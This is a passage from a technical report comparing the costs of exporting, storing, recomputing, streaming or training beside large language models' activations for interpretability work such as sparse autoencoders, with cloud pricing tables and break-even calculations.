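Sending the vectors for one site costs less than $17,000 even without compression, so a research group with a modest grant could avoid the risks of int4. Compression matters much more for exports of every layer. For the residual stream, int4 and the smaller token budget together reduce the price from $1.66 million to $16,600. The price falls by a factor of 100, while the data shrinks by a factor of 128, because the average rate is higher for small transfers.

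The int4 price for the MLP inputs and outputs is the least certain, since the compression tests covered only the residual stream.

### Private links

A customer who moves petabytes can rent a private connection to the cloud provider. It runs from the provider's network to a building where networks meet, and the customer has to arrange the line from there. The customer pays for the connection by the hour or month, but usually pays less per gigabyte.

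Google Cloud charges $23.28 an hour for a 100 Gbit/s circuit, another $1 an hour to attach it to the customer's cloud network, and $0.02 per GiB within the United States and Canada. Microsoft's *Experience a fast, reliable, and private connection to Azure* lists a pair of 100 Gbit/s ports at $50,000 a month plus $0.025 per GB, or $250,000 a month with unlimited data. A Local circuit also costs $50,000 a month and has no charge for outgoing data, but it reaches only one or two Azure regions in or near the same city.

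| Sending 33 PB in 102 days | Connection | Data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google private circuit | $59,000 | $615,000 | $675,000 |
| Azure, charged per GB | $168,000 | $826,000 | $993,000 |
| Azure, unlimited data | $838,000 | none | $838,000 |
| Azure, Local circuit | $168,000 | none | $168,000 |

These totals assume that the transfer reaches 30% of the link speed. At 60%, the connection charges would be half as high, and the unlimited plan would cost $419,000, less than the plan with a charge per gigabyte. Slow disks therefore raise the connection charges by lengthening the transfer.

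The Local circuit costs a tenth of what Microsoft charges for sending the same data over the internet. A faster circuit would cost even less, because Microsoft's 400 Gbit/s ports are four times as fast as its 100 Gbit/s ports but only three times the price. At the same 30% share, 33 PB would take 25 days and cost about $126,000. None of these figures includes the customer's own line, which could be expensive for a university far from the data centre.

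A private link is rarely worthwhile for small exports, because a full month of the 100 Gbit/s Local circuit costs less than ordinary egress only above about 0.9 PB.

### Who can avoid the charge?

The cheapest way to avoid egress charges is to keep the data in the same cloud region. AWS doesn't charge for transfers from its S3 storage service to another AWS service in the same region, even in a different customer's account. An AI company could store the vectors in S3, and a university could rent machines in that region to read them. The university would still pay for the machines, but it would save about $1.5 million in egress charges on 33 PB. Microsoft and Google both charge 2 cents per gigabyte to move data between North American regions, or more than $600,000 for 33 PB.

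The company that stores the data normally pays to transfer it out. AWS's *Amazon S3 FAQs* describe an option called Requester Pays, in which the downloader pays for the transfer instead. This lets a company offer an export without knowing how many people will download it, but it moves the cost to researchers, who are usually less able to afford it.

Microsoft waives internet egress charges for academic customers in its education programme if those charges would be less than 15% of their total monthly bill. To qualify, a university would have to spend at least $112,000 on Azure in the same month for the 262 TB export, or about $358,000 for 1 PB. The waiver doesn't cover private links. It also applies only to the university's own account, so it doesn't help if the AI company sends the data from its account.

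AWS and Microsoft also waive egress charges for customers who leave. AWS gives an approved customer 60 days to move everything and requires the customer to delete whatever remains or close the account. AWS may still charge for the transfer if it finds that the customer had another purpose. An AI company that exports a copy of some activations and keeps using the cloud would not qualify.

The EU Data Act is unlikely to help much either. Its rules on switching charges protect customers who are changing cloud providers, whereas an activation export gives a copy to someone else. AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing* page says that EU customers may request lower transfer rates under the Act for "eligible use cases", and refers them to customer support for details.

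### When the company owns the network

A company that runs its models in its own data centres and sends the data over its own network doesn't pay list prices. It has already paid for the cables and equipment, so an export costs little extra as long as the network has spare capacity. On a busy network, an export that takes up 30 Gbit/s for 102 days could delay other work or force the company to buy more capacity.

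At Google's hourly price, renting a private 100 Gbit/s circuit for 102 days costs $57,000, which is 4% of the lowest internet price for 33 PB in the table above. This is only a rough guide to the company's true cost, which is probably higher because the rental price excludes the long-distance line and the data charge. Even so, the comparison suggests that egress prices are a poor measure of that cost.

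The researcher's side may also pay nothing per gigabyte. The US laboratories sent their climate data over ESnet, a network that Berkeley Lab operates for the Department of Energy. If the researcher works in a commercial cloud instead, the provider doesn't charge for receiving the export but does charge for moving it out later.

### Sending hard drives

A company can also copy the vectors to hard drives and ship them. If each drive holds 30 TB and writes 250 MB per second, which is realistic for large current drives, filling one takes 33 hours. Reading it at the other end takes just as long.

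The 262 TB export fits on nine drives. Delivery takes just under five days if the company fills the drives in parallel, the courier takes two days, and the researcher reads the drives in parallel. A 100 Gbit/s link running at 30% of its capacity would transfer the export in 19 hours. Drives are faster for a university with a 1 Gbit/s connection, which would need at least 24 days to download the export.

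For larger exports, the speed depends on how many drives each side can run in parallel. One drive handles 2 Gbit/s, so 50 drives match a 100 Gbit/s link at full speed, and 200 match a 400 Gbit/s link. With 200 drives running at each end and a shipment leaving whenever a batch is full, 33 PB would be ready to use at the destination in about 11 days. The data would fill 1,101 drives, not counting spares for drives that fail on the way.

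A researcher who wants to keep 33 PB has to buy that much disk space anyway, so the drives may not be an extra expense. Sending the contents of one 30 TB drive over the internet costs $1,500 at 5 cents per gigabyte. If a drive costs less than that, buying one is cheaper than a single download, before labour and the courier's fee, and the researcher can reuse the drive.

This comparison holds only if the drives can be connected directly to the machines that store the vectors. A company with its own data centre can do that. If the vectors are in a rented cloud, the company would first have to download them and pay the egress charge, unless the cloud provider fills the drives itself.

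## Is it cheaper to store activations, recompute them or train beside the model?

Sending 262 TB of activations from one site of Llama 3.1 405B costs less than $17,000 in egress fees, but someone also has to store the vectors for as long as researchers use them. Anyone who can run the model could instead delete the vectors and recompute them from the same text when needed. Which is cheaper depends on the price of disk space, the price of GPU time and the amount of computation needed to produce each byte.

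### Storage and GPU prices in mid-2026

| Item | List price | In other units |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, Standard storage | $0.020 per GiB per month | $0.61 per TB per day |
| Google Cloud, Archive storage | $0.0012 per GiB per month | $0.04 per TB per day |
| Google Cloud, Rapid storage | $0.11 per GiB per month | $3.37 per TB per day |
| AWS, H100 GPU | $5.19 per hour | $41.53 per hour for eight |
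| AWS, H200 GPU | $5.97 to $6.87 per hour | $47.76 to $54.92 per hour for eight |
| AWS, B200 GPU | $12.36 per hour | $98.84 per hour for eight |
| Lambda, H100 GPU | $3.99 per hour | |

The storage prices come from Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* as of June 2026 and apply to a single region. As with AWS, machines in the same region can read the data for free. The GPU prices come from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* and are for GPUs reserved in advance in the United States. They applied from July 2026 until a revision due in October. Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* shows that smaller providers can be cheaper.

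GPU time has become more expensive, which makes recomputing activations less attractive. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) describes the July increase as the second of the year. An H100 cost $3.93 per hour in March 2025, according to an example on the AWS page, and the price rose by 32% over the next 16 months.

### How much computation is behind each byte?

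For each token, a dense model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its 12 × L × d² parameters (L is the number of layers and d the width), so

operations per token ≈ 24 × L × d²

(This leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention blocks, which add more for long texts.) In a 16-bit format, the residual stream takes 2 × d bytes at one layer and 2 × L × d bytes at all layers. Dividing the operations by the bytes gives

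one site: 12 × L × d operations per byte

all layers: 12 × d operations per byte

Recomputing activations for Llama 3.1 405B takes 24.8 million operations per byte for one site and 197,000 for all layers. Storage makes more sense for wider models, because doubling a model's width doubles the size of its vectors but quadruples the computation. Recomputing makes more sense as more layers are recorded, because the model computes all of them anyway.

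Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so processing a token takes 64 billion operations. That is 4.5 million operations per byte of activations for one site and 73,000 per byte for all layers.

An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Suppose it reaches 40% of that, or 400 trillion. A run of Llama 3.1 405B over 8 billion tokens then takes

8 × 10⁹ tokens × 8.1 × 10¹¹ operations ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ per second = 4,500 GPU-hours

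At AWS's price for an H100, this costs about $23,400. The last column of the next table shows how long the same money would keep the activations in Google Cloud's Standard storage.

| Recording of 8 billion tokens | Size | Storage per day | One run of the model | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, one site, fp32 | 115 TB | $70 | $520 | 7.4 days |
| Gemma 2 9B, three sites at every layer, fp32 | 15.1 PB | $9,270 | $520 | 1.3 hours |
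| Kimi K2, one site, bf16 | 115 TB | $70 | $1,850 | 26 days |
| Kimi K2, residual stream at every layer, bf16 | 7.0 PB | $4,280 | $1,850 | 10 hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B, one site, bf16 | 262 TB | $161 | $23,400 | 146 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B, residual stream at every layer, bf16 | 33.0 PB | $20,200 | $23,400 | 28 hours |

Storing activations from one site of Llama 3.1 405B for a few months is cheaper than running the model again, but storing them from every layer costs more than a new run within two days. Compression lengthens the time for which storage is cheaper in proportion to the compression ratio, so standardized int4 with zstd would extend the 28 hours to about six days.

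Archive storage costs much less per day, but Google Cloud bills for at least a year of it and charges $0.05 per GiB whenever someone reads the data. For one site of Llama 3.1 405B, a year of storage costs $3,500 and reading everything once costs $12,200, which together is less than the cost of rerunning the model. Reading the activations from every layer once would cost $1.5 million, 66 times the cost of rerunning the model.

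### Was storing really ten times cheaper for Gemma Scope?

Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They expected this to hold in general, although the exact numbers would depend on the model and the infrastructure. If 10 days of storage costs a tenth as much as regenerating the activations, storage becomes more expensive after 100 days, or after 1,000 days if that tenth covers 100 days of storage.

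At 2026 cloud prices, storing the activations from one site of Gemma 2 9B for 7.4 days costs as much as recomputing them. Storing them for 100 days would cost $7,000, or 13.5 times as much as a new run. Storing the activations from all sites for 100 days would cost $927,000, nearly 1,800 times as much as the run that produces them. Three assumptions could explain why the team reached the opposite result.

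One is cheap disks. Google doesn't pay its own list prices. If a 30 TB drive costs $900 and lasts five years, the disk space costs 1.6 cents per TB per day. Doubling that to cover servers, power and spare copies gives 3.3 cents, about 19 times less than the cloud price. The break-even for one site would then be about 140 days. (Google's own chips also cost it less than a cloud customer pays, which pulls the other way.)

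Another is slow harvesting. The calculation assumes 40% of peak speed, which is optimistic for a program that also has to save activations. Goodfire processed 14,000 tokens of Kimi K2 Thinking per second on eight GPUs, or about 112 trillion operations per second per GPU. If the GPUs were H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s for this work, that is 11% of the peak. At that rate, and with cheap disks, the break-even for one site of Gemma 2 9B would be about 490 days, well within the range the claim requires. The simpler program that Goodfire mentions would have been roughly 25 times slower than the one it used.

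If one run supplies all sites, the claim fails even under both assumptions. With cheap disks and harvesting at 11% of the peak, the break-even for every site of the 9B model is still under four days. The claim therefore seems to hold only if each SAE needs its own run of the model. Lieberum and colleagues do compare storage with regenerating the data "every time one wishes to train an SAE on it".

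Running Gemma 2 separately for each of the release's 2,000 or more SAEs would take roughly 8 × 10²² operations, even if every run stopped at the layer it was recording. The whole project used a little over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, or about 6.3 × 10²² operations, so separate runs would have roughly doubled the project's compute.

A single run of each of the two smaller models would have taken only about 130 GPU-hours, or $670 at AWS's price. But without storage, all 2,000 SAEs would have had to train at the same time. At eight chips each, as in the team's example, they would have needed 16,000 chips.

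The claim is therefore believable for a company that has its own disks and trains one SAE at a time, but not for a researcher who rents cloud storage for every layer. Goodfire's harvest of one site of Kimi K2, whose speed was measured, provides a test. Its 480 GPU-hours would cost about $2,870 at AWS's lowest H200 price, and the same money would store the resulting 33 TB for 142 days. Storing the activations for 10 days therefore costs less than a tenth as much as harvesting them again, but storing them for 100 days costs about 70% as much.

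### How many times will researchers use the data?

Suppose a team wants to train ten SAEs with 131,072 latents each on one site of Llama 3.1 405B, to compare sparsity settings. An SAE with M latents has 2 × M × d weights, and training takes about six operations per weight for each token: two to compute the reconstruction and four to compute the gradients. Training one of these SAEs on 8 billion tokens costs about $740 at AWS's H100 price, while running the model on the same tokens costs $23,400.

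| Way of training ten SAEs | Total cost |
|---|---|
| One run of the model, with all ten SAEs training at the same time | $30,800 |
| One run, storing the vectors for 100 days | $46,800 |
| A new run for each SAE | $241,000 |

Training all ten SAEs at once is cheapest, but the team has to choose every setting in advance. Lieberum and colleagues say generating activations on the fly would be better in this case, but they preferred to store the vectors so that they could vary the sparsity separately from other settings. For $16,000 more, the team in the example could examine each SAE before deciding on the next.

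But recomputing is cheaper if the team trains SAEs at every layer. Storing 33 PB for 100 days costs about $2 million, whereas ten runs of the model cost $234,000. Such a team should recompute, or store only the layers it expects to revisit.

NVIDIA recommends against storing activations for a related task, training draft models for speculative decoding. Its documentation page *nemo_automodel.components.datasets.llm.eagle3_cache* describes cached activations as "largely superseded by online training", in which the large model runs during training. The page makes an exception for people who retrain repeatedly on a fixed dataset of limited size, as the Gemma Scope team did.

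The sizes in NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.speculative.precompute_eagle3* help explain this advice. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the cache takes over 100 MB per sample of 2,048 tokens, because it contains vectors from three layers and the probabilities of thousands of possible next tokens. Reading one sample from a disk that delivers 1 GB per second takes 0.1 seconds, slightly longer than the 0.08 seconds an H100 at 40% of its peak needs to recompute it.

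For one site of Llama 3.1 405B, the activations for 2,048 tokens take up 67 MB, which the same disk reads in 0.07 seconds. Recomputing them takes 4.1 seconds of GPU time, about 60 times as long. NVIDIA's advice suits small models with a lot of data per token, but it doesn't suit exporting one site from a very wide dense model.

Draye and colleagues compared the two approaches for CLTs by measuring training time. Reading a cache was faster than computing activations on the fly, but creating it took extra time. Let c be the time to compute a batch of activations, w the extra time to write it and r the time to read it. If training uses each batch n times, caching is faster when

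c + w + n × r < n × c, or n > (c + w) ÷ (c − r)

For example, if writing activations to storage takes as long as computing them, and reading them back takes a fifth as long, caching becomes faster than recomputing at the third use. If reading takes as long as computing, caching never saves time.

Several machines can write different parts of the cache in parallel, so Draye and colleagues plot separate break-even points for different numbers of workers. With four workers in the example above, caching would save time from the first use. The cost would be the same as with one worker, because four machines running for an hour cost as much as one running for four hours.

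For a model as small as Llama 3.2 1B, cost hardly matters in choosing between storing activations and recomputing them. Running the model over 300 million tokens should take about half an H100-hour at 40% of peak throughput, or about $3. Storing the compressed 4 TB cache in the cloud would cost about $2.50 per day. Training the CLT took 17 hours on eight H100s, which would cost about $700, so the main reason for a cache is to keep those GPUs from waiting for activations.

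Draye and colleagues recommend computing activations on the fly for quick experiments with architectures and settings, while Lieberum and colleagues wanted a cache for that kind of tuning. Both can be right, because the choice depends on how often the cache is reused. A short test on a few million tokens ends before a cache saves enough work to justify building it, but someone who trains many SAEs on billions of tokens will reuse it often.

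### Streaming without a disk

A team can avoid both saving vectors to disk and rerunning the model by sending each vector from the GPUs that run the model to the GPUs that train on it. PyTorch's TorchSpec does this to train draft models. It holds the vectors briefly in Mooncake, a system for moving data between machines. Mooncake can use RDMA, which copies data directly from one machine's memory into another's, or an ordinary TCP connection.

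LMSYS's *SpecForge v0.3.0* describes a similar system in more detail:

1. A controller gives each machine that runs the large model a different set of texts.
2. The machine processes the texts and writes the activations to Mooncake.
3. The software sends the training machines a short reference to each sample, without the vectors.
4. The training machines use these references to fetch the vectors from Mooncake when they need a new batch.
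5. After each training step, the software records which samples it has used and deletes their vectors.

The large vectors and the short references travel by separate routes, so the controller never handles terabytes of data. If too many unused samples pile up, the model pauses until the training machines catch up. After a crash, the training machines can skip samples recorded as finished.

TorchSpec processed 6 billion tokens of Kimi K2.5 in 1,500 H200 GPU-hours, which would cost between $9,000 and $10,300 at AWS's prices. Storing the 344 TB of vectors for one month would have added about $6,400. On the recommended 16 GPUs, the job would take 94 hours, so the link between the two groups of machines would carry an average of 8.2 Gbit/s. A data centre could handle that easily, but it would fill most of a 10 Gbit/s connection to a university.

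Streaming also lets a team choose how many GPUs run the model and how many train. In a test with Qwen3 8B on eight GPUs, LMSYS used three for the model and five for training, and throughput was about 10% higher than in its older system, where both tasks shared the GPUs. For an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 405B, running the model takes 31 times as much computation as training the SAE, so one training GPU could keep up with about 31 GPUs running the model.

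An example in vLLM's *Multi-Node Training* makes five passes over the data and deletes each sample's activations after use, so the language model has to process the whole text five times. vLLM also supports a shared file system, which suits teams that want to keep the activations.

Streaming makes an experiment harder to repeat. A second run of the model may group the texts differently, which changes the order in which the GPU adds numbers and so the last digits of some values. In Yeung's GPT-2 tests, differences even smaller than these caused a retrained SAE to lose about 30% of its latents. A team that trains one SAE, changes a setting and streams the data again can't be sure which differences come from the setting. Training both versions on the same stream avoids this problem.

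The order of the data is less of a problem. Streaming rules out shuffling the full dataset, but Lieberum and colleagues shuffled theirs only in groups of about a million vectors. They suspected, but didn't test, that a perfect shuffle would not improve the SAEs much. A million vectors from one site of Llama 3.1 405B take 33 GB, which fits in one machine's main memory.

### Exporting the dictionary instead of the data

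If the company trains the SAE where the model runs, only the finished dictionary has to leave the building. For Llama 3.1 405B, a dictionary with 2²⁰ latents takes up

2 × 1,048,576 latents × 16,384 values × 2 bytes = 68.7 GB

The first 2 is for the encoder and the decoder. The file is about 3,800 times smaller than the 262 TB of activations used to train the SAE, and sending it costs about $6 at ordinary egress prices. A dictionary with 131,072 latents takes up 8.6 GB, so one for each of the 126 layers would take up 1.1 TB.

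The saving is much smaller for a CLT, because each latent has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and every later one. With 65,536 latents per layer, as in the CLT that Draye and colleagues trained, a CLT for Llama 3.1 405B would have 8.7 trillion weights and take up 17.5 TB in bf16. That is only about 140 times less than the 2.48 PB of activations from 300 million tokens. The CLT would have over 20 times as many weights as Llama itself, so a company would probably train a smaller one.

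Training beside the model usually means using other GPUs in the same data centre. The weights of Kimi K2.5 leave about 8 GB free on each of eight H100s, according to PyTorch, or 69 GB on each of eight H200s. During training, each SAE weight commonly takes 16 bytes, because the software also stores its gradient and two running averages.

| SAE | Memory during training |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2, 131,072 latents | 30 GB |
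| Kimi K2, 1 million latents | 240 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 131,072 latents | 69 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 1 million latents | 550 GB |

The smallest of these SAEs would fit into the 64 GB of total free memory on the eight H100s if the batches were small. The million-latent SAE for Kimi K2 would need H200s. The one for Llama 3.1 405B would need at least seven H100s to itself.

At AWS's prices, the company would spend about $23,400 to run Llama 3.1 405B over 8 billion tokens and $5,900 to train the million-latent SAE. It would have to run the model for a raw export too, so training the SAE adds $5,900, which is less than the $16,800 in egress charges for 262 TB.

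To help the researcher interpret the latents, the company could add the 45 GB of sparse codes for a 100-million-token search set, which would bring the total to 114 GB.

But the researcher depends on the company's choice of text, layer and training settings. If the SAE turns out to have many dead latents, the researcher can't retrain it and has to ask the company for another run. They also have to trust the company's account of how it trained the SAE.

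### Sending the code to the model

Researchers can keep more control by sending their code to the machines that run the model. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an academic service in the United States, lets them do this with open-weight models. A researcher writes a program with nnsight, a Python library for reading and changing a model's activations. NDIF runs the program alongside the model and returns only the values the researcher chose to save.

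The results are often much smaller than the activations. To compute a steering vector for Llama 3.1 405B from 10,000 texts, a researcher might use one activation from each text, which totals 328 MB in bf16. The program can average them on the server and return a single 33 kB vector. A test of how much an SAE's reconstructions harm the model's predictions returns one number.

This arrangement allows experiments that no stored dataset can support, because a recording contains only what the model did on the original text. For example, the program can change an activation at layer 50 and observe the effect on layer 51 and on the model's answer.

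Training a large SAE is a poor fit for a shared service. Running Llama 3.1 405B over 8 billion tokens takes 4,500 GPU-hours in the estimate above, and other researchers would have to wait while the job ran. The program would also need to keep the SAE's weights in memory throughout. Short jobs, such as checking a few latents or testing a probe, are a better use of the service.

A company could offer remote execution for a closed model, but it would have to limit what programs can return, or a researcher could export every activation. A limit of 1 GB per day would allow about 30,500 vectors from Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, exporting the activations at one site for 8 billion tokens would take over 700 years, but averages, test scores and small samples would fit easily within the limit. The company would also need to check the results for hidden model weights.

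### What only a raw export allows

| Arrangement | Data sent for one site of Llama 3.1 405B | What the outside researcher gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Raw export to disk | 262 TB, once | Experiments that change the model's activations |
| Streaming to the researcher | 262 TB for every run | The same experiments, exact repeatability and tuning SAEs one at a time without new runs |
| SAE trained by the company | 69 GB, or 114 GB with examples | Control over training, and methods that the company won't run |
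| Remote execution | From a few bytes up to the service's limit | Long training jobs and private code |

With raw vectors on disk, a researcher can try a method that didn't exist when the company recorded them. Several groups can train different dictionaries on identical data, so differences in their results can't come from the recording. Researchers can also work without showing the company their code, and can continue after the company retires the model.

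An outside auditor with the raw vectors can check whether an SAE reconstructs them as well as the company reports, but can't tell from the vectors alone whether they came from the model the company sells. The company could have recorded them from an earlier version with the same width.

A mixed arrangement would preserve most of this freedom while exporting a small fraction of the data. The company could send the researcher raw activations from one site for a sample of 20 million tokens, which take up 655 GB and cost under $60 to send. The researcher would use them to develop and test a training method, then give the code to the company. The company would run it beside the model on 8 billion tokens, without the larger dataset leaving the data centre.
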